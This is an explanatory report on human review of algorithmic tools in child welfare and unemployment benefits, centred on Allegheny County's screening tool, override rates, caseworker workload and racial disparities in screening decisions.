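# Human oversight of AI in short-staffed public services: lessons from child welfare and benefits algorithms

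## How the tools work and what human oversight means

Human oversight of AI in public services is an arrangement in which an official reviews what software has scored, decided or written about a person, and has the power to change it. Child welfare and benefits agencies have used such software for more than a decade. Some rank reports of child abuse by risk, some search benefit records for overpayments and fraud, and some have lately begun to draft case notes with it. They usually promise that a person stays in charge. Many US states now bringing AI into unemployment insurance draw on shared frameworks that stress human review, notice and appeal, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?*

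Human oversight is harder to maintain when workload is high, meaning that many cases, calls or reviews are waiting relative to the staff available. Review can then become nominal oversight, which is formally in place but rarely changes an outcome because the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to disagree.

### The path of a child maltreatment report

In the United States, a child welfare case usually begins with a call to a hotline, most often from a teacher, police officer, doctor or other professional. Hotline staff either screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) lists common reasons for screening out a report: it does not concern abuse or neglect, it contains too little information, or another agency should handle it. Some states also send lower-risk reports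 to an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family's needs without making a finding about maltreatment.

After a report is screened in, a caseworker makes contact within hours or days, and may speak with the parents, the child, doctors and teachers. The worker then finds the allegation substantiated or unsubstantiated. The agency's next step depends on the danger to the child, according to the Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020). The agency may close the case, offer services in the home, or ask a court to order services or the child's removal. It can move a child believed to be in immediate danger during the investigation.

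Child welfare agencies received about 4.365 million calls about suspected maltreatment in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal figures. They found 532,228 children to be victims. Child Welfare Monitor warns against reading that as a count of maltreated children, since states define and prove maltreatment differently. Maine's victim rate, for example, is more than ten times New Jersey's. The warning also applies to software, because a model trained on agency records learns from past agency decisions.

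*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how one large county in the western United States screens child welfare reports. A hotline supervisor sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police and most other reports to a team made up of a facilitator and up to three caseworkers. The team has one hour to review up to four reports. For each one, it reads the caller's account, the family's earlier reports and any criminal history, then decides whether to screen the report out, assess the family informally or open a formal investigation. On busy days, the lead supervisor alone decides on any reports the team did not reach. Caseworkers then have 60 days to complete an assessment.

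Investigators also have heavy workloads. The Children's Bureau calculated that investigation and alternative response workers in the 43 states with usable figures completed an average of 66 responses each in fiscal year 2023. A worker who handled that many and took the full 60 days for each would have about eleven open at once.

### The path of a benefit claim

In US unemployment insurance, a benefits claim follows an equivalent path. Someone who has lost a job applies, and an official gathers facts to decide whether they qualify. In Arizona, the official may contact the claimant, the former employer or both, according to the Arizona Department of Economic Security's *How are Unemployment Overpayments Determined?* If the claim succeeds, the agency starts paying and keeps checking the claim. Many of these checks are computer matches between claim files and another database, such as the National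 Directory of New Hires. A "hit" means that the records appear to conflict, for instance because someone drawing benefits also appears to have started work.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) sets out what a state must do before it treats a hit as a debt. Staff must verify the information independently, contact the claimant and allow a chance to rebut it, and payments must continue in the meantime. The agency may issue a written decision only after these steps, and the decision must give the facts, the legal basis, the possible penalties and the way to appeal. Where state law allows the agency to waive a debt, it may not start collecting until it has ruled on a waiver request or the time for making one has passed. Agency staff, not an automated system, must make any finding of fraud, because it depends on credibility and intent. The Department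 still lists the letter as active.

Arizona sorts overpayments into three classes: "administrative", where the claimant was not at fault; "non-fraud", where the claimant made an honest mistake; and "fraud". Penalties and interest depend on the class, and a claimant who disputes a fraud or non-fraud label has 15 days to appeal. If staff miss an error, the claimant therefore gets a bill with a short deadline for appeal and has to find the error themselves.

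### Three kinds of tool

A *predictive risk model* is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a child's removal from home. It ranks cases by that likelihood, and staff see the result as a risk score, often from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest). In the best-known example, the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, each score stands for one twentieth of the ranked probabilities (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

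Haim and Vaithianathan give the construction of their county's model in some detail. The developers took 221,519 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child in each report, with removal from home within 24 months as the outcome to predict. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a case into a total *z* and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

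A technique called LASSO pushes the weights of unhelpful facts towards zero. The model draws on 460 facts, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's history with child welfare. Its accuracy, measured as "area under the curve", is 76.2 percent. This means that, given one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it did not, the model ranks the removed child higher about 76 times in 100.

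By design, the model ignores the current allegation. A family with no history can get a low score on the day a doctor phones about an infant's broken arm. So the human has to put together two things, the score and the call, and decide whether the call changes the picture. (The more common American tool, Structured Decision-Making, works differently: it adds and deducts points according to workers' own answers to standard questions.)

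A *rule-based system* decides cases by applying fixed instructions to data, such as raising a debt whenever recorded wages exceed the wages a claimant declared. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from averaged income, is an example. Such a system can calculate correctly and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose a cleaner earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully declares no earnings for the other nine. A rule that spreads the wages evenly assigns $400 to every week, which makes the nine truthful declarations look false. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL No. 01-16, Change 1* generally bars states from spreading a quarter's wages this way when they lack the information to assign the wages to particular weeks. The reviewer of a rule-based decision has to check both the facts that went in and whether the rule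 suits the case.

A *language model* writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. These services use language models mainly in AI note-takers, which transcribe a conversation and then use the model to draft a summary or case record, and in question-answering assistants, which draft replies to questions about, for example, eligibility rules. Either tool can produce a hallucination, which is a statement that the source material does not support, and either can leave out something important. The social worker is asked to compare the draft with what the family said, sometimes in an hour-long conversation, and the benefits clerk is asked to compare the answer with the regulation. Both are checking a text against its source rather than deciding whether they agree with a recommendation.

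What counts as an error also differs from tool to tool. Someone can look up whether a claimant owes money or whether a mother said a particular sentence. A risk score is a forecast, so a single outcome does not prove it wrong. If a child with a score of 20 stays safely at home, the score may still have been sound, just as a 70 percent chance of rain may have been a sound forecast for a day that stayed dry. Showing that a score was wrong requires other evidence, such as a miscalculated input.

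### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Automation bias means following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into two types of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, as when a screener closes a worrying report with a low score. In a commission error, a person acts on a mistaken output, as when a clerk confirms a debt without opening the claimant's payslips. Earlier research, much of it on airline cockpits and medical diagnosis, suggests that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely on a tool more. Having to answer to others for the result makes them rely on it less.

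Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people disregard a tool even when it is informative. People rely less on software after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, though having some control over its output can reduce this reaction. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found aversion in forecasting tasks, where some error is unavoidable, and automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a knowable answer exists. Staff might therefore resist child-risk scores more than fraud flags, but this is only a rough expectation because the offices differ in many ways besides the task.

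Both ideas come largely from the study of individual judgment, whereas Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) starts from the structure of the job. Lipsky called teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others "street-level bureaucrats" because they deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. They are trained to respond to each person individually, but demand exceeds what their offices can handle, so they ration their attention. They sort people into types and develop routines for each type. These routines treat people fairly at best, but they can slide into stereotyping and favouritism. Lipsky argues more broadly that the routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

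Offices that adopt a risk score or a fraud flag already use shortcuts of this kind. The new tool may replace a worse shortcut, or it may give a tired worker a respectable reason to stop reading the file. Lipsky's account does not settle which, but it suggests that an instruction to "use professional judgment" will have little effect if nobody has time to use it.

### Measuring whether oversight works

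Agencies often point to overrides as proof that staff are in control. An override is a staff decision that departs from what the tool recommends or sets as the default. The trouble is that a careless worker and a careful one can both override a great deal. What matters is whether the overrides fall on the tool's mistakes, which requires two rates:

override gap = (override rate when the tool is wrong) − (override rate when the tool is right)

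Comparing how often staff override mistaken and sound outputs is similar to a comparison that De-Arteaga and colleagues made with the Allegheny data. A corrective override is one made when the tool was wrong. The gap is the override rate for mistaken outputs minus the rate for sound ones. A gap of 100 percentage points would mean that staff overrode every mistaken output and no sound ones. A gap of zero means that overrides were unrelated to the tool's errors, and a negative gap means that staff overrode sound outputs at a higher rate than mistaken ones.

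In a hypothetical example, a tool makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 100 cases and is wrong in 20 of them. Three offices review the same 100 cases.

| | Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | Right outputs overridden (of 80) | Overall override rate | Override gap | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10 | 40 | 50% | 0 points | 50 |
| Office B | 16 | 4 | 20% | 75 points | 8 |
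| Office C | 1 | 4 | 5% | 0 points | 23 |

Office A has the highest override rate, but deciding each case by coin toss would have produced the same rate. Its staff corrected 10 errors and introduced 40, so the public would have been better off with no review. Office B overrode less than half as often as Office A and cut the errors from 20 to 8. Nominal oversight tends to produce data like Office C's, yet Office C has the same gap as Office A.

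When a tool is rarely wrong, the gap can be large even though staff spoil more decisions than they fix. Suppose 4 outputs in 100 are wrong, and staff override 3 of those 4 along with 12 of the 96 right ones. The gap is 62.5 percentage points, but staff have fixed 3 decisions and spoiled 12. The gap also weighs all mistakes equally, although missing a case of serious abuse is worse than making a needless visit to a family. Measuring the gap also requires knowing when the tool was wrong. Agencies seldom know this, so the useful evidence tends to come from accidents, audits and court cases. For a language model, the measure has to count statements rather than cases, comparing how often staff correct false sentences with how often they alter true ones. Omissions need a separate count because a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page to correct.

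### Whether there is time to review

A simpler sum comes before any of this, and an agency can do it before it buys the software:

review hours needed per week = flags per week × minutes per proper review ÷ 60

Suppose a benefits office receives 300 flags a week, and a proper review takes 40 minutes, enough to read the file, phone the claimant and check with the employer. Reviewing every flag properly would take 200 hours a week, but the office has five reviewers who can each give 25 hours, or 125 in total. It can review about 187 flags properly and add the other 113 to a backlog each week, or it can spend 25 minutes on each flag and drop some of the steps. The phone call is an obvious step to drop, but it is also the one most likely to reveal a false flag, a case the tool wrongly marks as fraudulent or risky.

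The same calculation applies to the western county's screening meetings. Four people review four reports in an hour, so each report gets 15 minutes of discussion and one hour of staff time. When there are too many reports for the meeting and a supervisor decides the rest alone, the agency may still record a human decision in every case, but the staff time behind those decisions has probably fallen sharply.

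An agency with too few staff hours to review flagged cases can hire reviewers, or it can raise the threshold so that the tool flags fewer cases, but it will then miss some real ones. Time saved elsewhere may not help as much as managers hope. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Lipsky's observation that street-level agencies tend to use extra capacity to handle more cases at the same quality. An office that saves ten hours a week with an AI note-taker could use them to check the notes, but it will also have families waiting for a first visit.

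## Allegheny County: when call screeners corrected wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a predictive risk model at its child welfare hotline. A software fault then distorted some of the risk scores that staff saw, which made it possible to check whether they caught the tool's errors. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

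### How the tool works

Allegheny County has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. State law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the legal definition of abuse, so the model matters only for the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. These make up 85 percent of all reports, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Until 2016, the hotline's call screeners used professional judgment to decide which of them to investigate. Screeners could look up each person's history in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child welfare files with records from other public systems. But they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and the county could not tell whether they had looked.

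The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses this history into a single number. Its developers trained the first version on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and could draw on 800 facts, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The facts included earlier contact with child welfare, criminal and juvenile records, behavioral health and the use of public benefits. The tool does not use race as a predictor.

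Version 1 consisted of two models. One estimated how likely a child was to be reported again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county screened the report in. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest of these scores. One child's long record could therefore determine the score for the whole household.

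If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labeled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still close the report if a supervisor approved. This version had no default decision for low scores.

The county has since changed both the model and the defaults. In November 2018 it dropped the model of repeat reports, reasoning that a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) notes that the second version also stopped using benefits records and began using birth records. The same update added a low-risk default, which now sets the decision to screen out when the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7 years old. The high-risk default now covers scores of 18 to 20 where at least one child is under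 16. In both cases the screener sees a notice instead of the score. Supervisors may override either default, but the rules require their explicit approval only for closing a high-risk report.

The order of work matters too. Under Version 1, the screener gathered information, assessed the child's risk and safety, and made a recommendation before running the tool. The supervisor then received the report with its score and made the final decision. Investigators, who work in other offices, never see the score.

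### Scores that came out wrong

Some scores were wrong because some of the live database queries that fed the model returned zero in error, so the model could count a family with several earlier reports as having none. A milder problem was that some facts changed after the call, for example when the county later named a different person as the alleged perpetrator. Most of the scores screeners saw were still equal or close to the correct ones.

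De-Arteaga and colleagues studied screening decisions from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that spans the tool's launch. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports containing 27,575 child records.

The researchers looked first at scores that were too high. Staff screened in 66 percent of the reports with the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those where the label was wrong, meaning that no child's corrected removal score reached 18.

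The results are more striking for scores that were too low. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. Even when the removal score on screen was more than 12 points too low, a report that should have had the mandatory label was as likely to be investigated as one that had it. The results of the investigations tended to support the screeners' decisions. In the same 11-to-15 band, the agency opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

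### Applying the override gap

Staff overrode 43 percent of the wrong mandatory labels and 34 percent of all mandatory labels, a gap of about 9 percentage points. Nearly all of the mandatory labels were right.

That gap is small and is probably based on very few cases. In a 2022 re-analysis covering the same months, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted 41 wrongly labeled reports and 891 rightly labeled. With 41 cases, the margin of error on the 57 percent figure is about 15 points either way, so the true rate could easily be 66 percent or more.

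The re-analysis also compared wrongly labeled reports with unlabeled reports that had similar corrected scores. The wrong label seems to have made staff more likely to investigate. The families in the wrongly labeled reports were also less likely to receive services afterwards, which suggests that some of those investigations were unnecessary. Neither result passed the researchers' test of statistical significance, but they read the pattern as a hint of automation bias. This is compatible with the 9-point gap, because staff can be more skeptical of wrong labels than of right ones and still follow the wrong ones too often.

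Missing labels were far more common than wrong ones. The counts in the re-analysis imply that 2,849 reports should have carried the mandatory label but 1,958 of them, more than two thirds, did not. Staff screened in these unlabeled reports at about the same rate as labeled ones. Version 1 set no default for lower scores, so screening in a report with a score of 13 was not strictly an override. If such decisions still count as departures from the tool, the gap in the 11-to-15 band is about 30 points. That is more than three times the gap for the mandatory label, and the evidence for it is much better.

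The screeners were good at noticing danger that the score had understated, but it is hard to tell from 41 cases whether they were also good at resisting false alarms. The difference matters for benefits algorithms because a fraud flag is usually a false alarm.

### Correcting the score or ignoring it

Allegheny's screeners did not follow the tool blindly, since they did not treat all reports showing a 13 alike. But screeners who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern by responding to family histories that were worse than a 13 would suggest. The data on wrong scores therefore cannot show whether screeners considered the score and overrode it or ignored it altogether.

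The evidence that staff used the tool at all comes from comparing decisions before and after its launch. In the original study, the share of reports screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent among those that warranted the mandatory label. The overall rate stayed near 45 percent, probably because the county investigates about as many reports as it has staff for. The re-analysis, which selected its reports differently and controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation, found most of the change among these highest-risk reports. Across all scores, the link between score and decision was no stronger after the launch than before, although some checks suggested that it had strengthened at the upper end. Some apparent corrections at middling scores may therefore be screeners deciding as they had before the launch.

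The result still has value, because a family wrongly scored at 13 benefits from a screener who reads the file, whatever that screener thinks of the tool. But the study is weaker evidence for a partnership between staff and software than its title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, implies.

The study also used an unusual standard of correctness, counting a score as wrong if it differed from the one the same model would have produced with the right inputs. Even the corrected score is only a forecast, and it does not account for the current allegation. A supervisor who closed a correctly labeled report because the caller had misunderstood what they saw would therefore appear in the data as overriding a sound output.

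De-Arteaga and colleagues partly answer this by looking at what happened after the investigation. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly. But this check covers only the reports that staff screened in, and investigators may have reacted to the same family history that raises the model's score. The errors were also not random, since the researchers could partly predict them from the features of a case. Neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault. Reports with understated scores may have differed from the rest in ways that the corrected score does not capture.

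The screeners' access to the original records probably mattered most. The fault corrupted the model's copy of the data but left the Data Warehouse intact, so a screener could open the file, see a string of earlier reports and question the low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite this access, along with the time to use it, as a likely reason for the result. They add that many of the screeners had learned to read such records before the tool existed, and that newer staff might do worse. The screeners had also made a recommendation before they saw the score, so they could compare the two.

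Few errors are this easy to catch. Checking the file would not have exposed an error in the Data Warehouse, because the score and the file would have agreed, or a model that had the right inputs but gave too much weight to, say, an old arrest. The screeners compensated for the fault case by case but do not seem to have diagnosed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have spotted the false zeros if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

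Neither version of the study compares busy days with quiet ones. This gap matters because the hotline was getting busier at the time, and staff now make more than 80 screening decisions a day. The next section covers evidence from interviews and observation on how workload and experience shape the use of the tool.

### Did decisions improve overall?

A county wants its staff to correct the tool's errors, but it also wants them to make better decisions with the tool than they did without it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, tested this under a contract with the county by comparing about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of use because an early rule had kept the tool from scoring many newborns and young babies.

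The evaluation counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the county then took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose from 42.9 to 46.6 percent. The evaluation counted a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy for these decisions fell from 85.0 to 84.3 percent, a change that may be due to chance.

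Adjusted for changes in the mix of cases, the gain was roughly 24 more children a month whom the county investigated with good reason. Almost all of them were white. The share of accurate screen-ins rose from 39.3 to 46.4 percent among white children, but only from 47.3 to 47.5 percent among Black children. The improvement also faded somewhat over time. Among the 11 screeners who handled enough reports in both periods, decisions did not become significantly more consistent.

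The tool's own effect is hard to isolate for two reasons. The county made other changes at the same time, narrowing the age range for compulsory home assessments and giving screeners a larger part in recommending decisions. The "after" period also overlaps with the software fault, so the evaluation measured a tool that often gave wrong scores. A working version might have done better, although staff who were reading the files closely enough to make up for bad scores may have had less to gain from good ones.

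### The dispute over race

Over half of the reports to the county's child welfare office involve a Black child, while 13.5 percent of county residents are Black. Critics feared that a model trained on public agency records would worsen this disparity, while the county hoped it would limit biased judgments. Both sides can cite supporting research.

Cheng and colleagues found that the tool alone would have produced a Black–white gap in screen-in rates of 20 percentage points, which staff cut to 9. The team later revised these figures in an extended analysis, which one of its members summarizes in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool alone would have investigated 68 percent of Black children and 50 percent of white children, a gap of 18 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50 and 43 percent,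 a gap of 7 points. In interviews, staff said they thought the tool scored families too high for past contact with public systems, and that they read such records in context.

The tool-only rule would have led to investigations of many more children of both races, which weakens this comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed the problem in their re-analysis by limiting the hypothetical rule to the same number of investigations as staff chose. The racial gap was still wider under the tool-only rule, at 15 points compared with 9 under staff decisions.

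Rittenhouse and colleagues also examined the gap before the tool's launch, using 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to September 2019. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. The launch cut this gap by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. The effect was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where the gap shrank by 6 points, or about 65 percent. They also estimate that the gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48 percent, though this result is less statistically certain.

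Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it on other projects, as the paper discloses. The raw rates in the 2019 evaluation support their finding by showing a similar narrowing, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in the gap after the launch.

The table gives the Black–white gap in screen-in rates, in percentage points. The studies cover different years and define the groups slightly differently, so comparisons within a row are more useful than comparisons between rows.

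| Study | Staff before the tool | Tool alone | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupLens, from the extended analysis | 9 | 18 | 7 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, re-analysis | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | 9.4 | not estimated | 7.4 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | not estimated | 7.6 |

The two groups of researchers agree about the last column, but Cheng and colleagues compare it with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare it with the staff alone. The value in that column can be smaller than both.

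Advice with a wide racial gap can lead people to decisions with a narrower one, as an invented example shows. Take 100 reports about Black families, of which 40 score high, and 100 about white families, of which 20 score high. Before the tool, staff investigate 75 percent of the high-scoring Black families, 50 percent of the high-scoring white families, and 40 percent of everyone else. After the county introduces a default for high scores, staff investigate 80 percent of high-scoring families of either race and, to keep the total manageable, 30 percent of the others.

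| | Black families investigated (of 100) | White families investigated (of 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 30 + 24 = 54 | 10 + 32 = 42 | 12 points |
| Tool alone (every high score, nobody else) | 40 | 20 | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool | 32 + 18 = 50 | 16 + 24 = 40 | 10 points |

The tool's own racial gap is wide because more Black families score high. The gap in staff decisions narrows because the default makes staff treat high-scoring white families as seriously as high-scoring Black ones. Something like this seems to have happened in Allegheny County. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool disproportionately added white children at high risk of removal to those investigated, which fits the 2019 finding that accuracy improved almost entirely for white children.

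The remaining disagreement is about which comparison matters. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-only scenario as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people. Cheng and colleagues reply in effect that critics fear the tool will be used that way, perhaps to save money. The comparison with existing staff is the relevant one for a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool. But the comparison with the tool alone is a fair warning to any county tempted to cut the time its screeners spend on each report, since hurried staff may begin to follow the tool's answers.

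The narrowing should also be interpreted with caution. In the yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool arrived and then widened again, and only the reduction among the highest scores lasted. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in each group. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared Black and white children with the same likelihood of entering foster care within six months if left at home. By this test, the unexplained gap fell from 8.8–10.4 percent to 6.2–7.2 percent. The rate at which the county closed a report and then removed the child within six months also fell, by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Both tests treat removal as a sign of real maltreatment, but officials and judges decide on removals and can be biased too.

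### The outside audit and the limits of an override

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights questions, published an outside audit of the tool in 2023. They treated the developers' technical choices as policy decisions. Among other things, they objected to the use of criminal justice and behavioral health records, and of facts about a family's past that keep affecting its score however much the family changes.

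Giving each report the score of its highest-scoring child is another choice of this kind. Scores of 18 to 20 are defined as the top 15 percent of children in the ranking. Yet 26 percent of the reports in the re-analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues should have carried the mandatory label, presumably in part because a report with four children has four chances of reaching 18. Reports involving Black children tend to list more children, so the rule can burden Black families more even though it doesn't mention race.

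A supervisor can override the label on one family's report but cannot change the rule that produced it. Comparing the shown and corrected scores would not reveal a problem with that rule, because the corrected score follows it too.

The county's 2024 research summary does not discuss the audit, but it responds to similar complaints from a 2022 study in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, talked about tools of this type. The summary says their concerns "did not appear justified" and notes that nobody had shown them the evidence on racial gaps. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also cites an independent ethical review in which the reviewers judged the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the county's earlier approach.

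## Caseload, monitoring and experience: studies of caseworkers at work

Allegheny County's screening records show what hotline staff decided, but not why they disagreed with a score or whether they did so less often when they were busy. Researchers later studied these questions by watching screeners at work and comparing decisions across staff and workloads.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, roughly five years after the tool's launch. They watched screeners take 32 calls, 7 of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and asked staff to think aloud as they decided. They also watched two supervisors make 14 final decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. The study can show how staff reason, but its sample is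 too small to show how common a habit is.

### What screeners knew and what the county told them

Screeners used the phone call as well as the records. Some families seemed to have high scores mainly because separated parents kept reporting each other, and each report can raise the next score. In one case, a screener thought a father's history had raised the score but knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the tool. In another, they screened in a low-scoring report because the caller gave worrying details about a visiting relative who was missing from the tool's data. Since 2018 the model has used the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or a caregiver's substance abuse, but it cannot use details like these.

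De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that screeners caught wrong scores by checking them against other information. Kawakami and colleagues see their own observations as support for this, but they did not test whether the overrides were right. A screener who attributes a series of reports to a custody fight may understand the family well or may be overlooking a child in danger.

At middling scores, Allegheny's screeners were probably ignoring the tool more often than correcting it. In the interviews, staff said that scores between about 10 and 14 were hard to interpret and that they generally disregarded them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, report the same habit in transcripts of Colorado team meetings.

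The county publishes technical documents about the tool, but it told its staff little about the model because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most staff remembered only basic training in how to run the tool, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked. Staff tried to work it out themselves by guessing scores before running the tool, discussing surprising results, and sometimes running a report with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

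Caseworkers had correctly learned that earlier reports and younger children raised a score, but some still thought that receiving benefits counted, although the county had removed benefits records from the tool in 2018. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change to the inputs. Staff who cannot predict how the tool normally behaves will probably struggle to notice when it malfunctions. Several caseworkers said that knowing more about the model would help them judge when to trust it.

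### Monitoring and the pressure to agree

A supervisor who closes a report labeled high-risk must explain why in writing. The tool's designers meant this step to make staff stop and think, and partly to collect feedback about wrong scores. Staff found it tedious, and some gave up commenting. They said the county often didn't respond, and when it did, it tended to explain why the score was right.

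Managers also tracked how often staff overrode the label, and an internal analytics team held monthly meetings about it. Staff knew of no official limit, but some believed they had gone over an unspoken one in certain months. Some admitted they sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. One supervisor described talking screeners through reports that combined a high score with a mild allegation: "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to.

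This is a small group's account of its own motives. In the tool's first 17 months, staff overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, which does not suggest they were afraid to disagree. But the interviews took place several years later, and Kawakami and colleagues did not measure whether the override rate had fallen.

Staff may also have underestimated the tool's influence on them. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation, then switched one from screen out to screen in while a researcher watched. The score was high, but not high enough to trigger the label. The order of work may matter, because in the process that Kawakami and colleagues describe, screeners see the score before they make a recommendation, rather than after as in Version 1, and so can abandon a first impression without leaving a record.

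The county has good reason to track overrides, since ignoring an informative score can also harm children. But pressure to reduce the number of overrides may discourage sound ones along with careless ones, particularly those based on something a caller said, which is harder to document than an old case file. Managers would learn more by reviewing a random sample of overrides in detail, along with a sample of cases where staff agreed with the tool.

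### When caseloads rise

Caseworkers pushed in the opposite direction from management. Some had complained to a supervisor about high-scoring reports that the supervisor had screened in under pressure, against the supervisor's own judgment. These decisions were hard to explain to caseworkers, who never see the score. Researchers watched the same supervisor close a report with a score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers. One screener estimated that following the tool every time would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers.

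In *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a county's records to look for an effect of workload. The draft does not name the county, but two of its five authors, Justine Galbraith and Lindsey Lacey, worked for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services. The other three, Yanhan Tang, Zhaohui Jiang and Alan Scheller-Wolf, were at Carnegie Mellon University. A longer version, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, uses data from January 2017 to November 2022.

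In the longer version, final decisions departed from the score 36 percent of the time. The researchers chose the cut-off themselves, counting a departure whenever staff closed a report that scored 15 or more, or investigated one that scored less. The figure is not an override rate, because investigating a report that scored 14 counts as a departure even though the tool did not recommend against it.

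Both drafts describe more departures when workload is low or high than when it is moderate. Staff tended to investigate more low-scoring reports in quiet periods and to close more high-scoring ones in busy periods. The link between workload and investigation looks substantial. The longer draft estimates that a report with a 50 percent chance of investigation would have about a 43 percent chance if the county had 100 more open cases (the average is about 1,900).

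Tang and colleagues see this as a strength of human review, because staff can consider workload and the tool does not. A more worrying reading is that the county runs out of capacity and leaves high-risk children uninvestigated. Which reading is more accurate depends partly on which reports staff leave out when they have to investigate fewer. In this invented example, half of 100 reports score 15 or more, and a busy county cuts its investigations from 60 to 48.

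| | High scores investigated (of 50) | Low scores investigated (of 50) | Departures from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 40 | 20 | 10 + 20 = 30 |
| Busy week, cutting only low scores | 40 | 8 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Busy week, cutting both groups equally | 32 | 16 | 18 + 16 = 34 |

If staff dropped only low-scoring reports, departures would fall as workload rose. An increase means they are also closing high-scoring reports, so it matters whether the U's rise at high workloads is real.

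For open cases, the evidence is weak. The longer draft estimates how the log-odds of a departure vary with the number of open cases, *L*, counted in tens:

change in log-odds = −0.128*L* + 0.0003*L*²

This curve reaches its lowest point at *L* = 0.128 ÷ (2 × 0.0003), or about 2,130 open cases. The busiest day in the data had 2,129. The draft rounds the second coefficient to a single digit, so the true low point could be anywhere from about 1,820 to 2,570, and departures may have either fallen throughout the range of the data or started to rise within it. The longer draft finds no U shape for the number of open investigations.

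The earlier draft has better evidence of an increase. It also measured calls per screener, and departures were lowest, by its estimates, at about 2.4 calls a day, below the average of 2.85. Departures therefore seem to have risen on busy days at the hotline. However, that draft defined departures differently, excluding decisions on middling scores, and the longer draft did not repeat the test.

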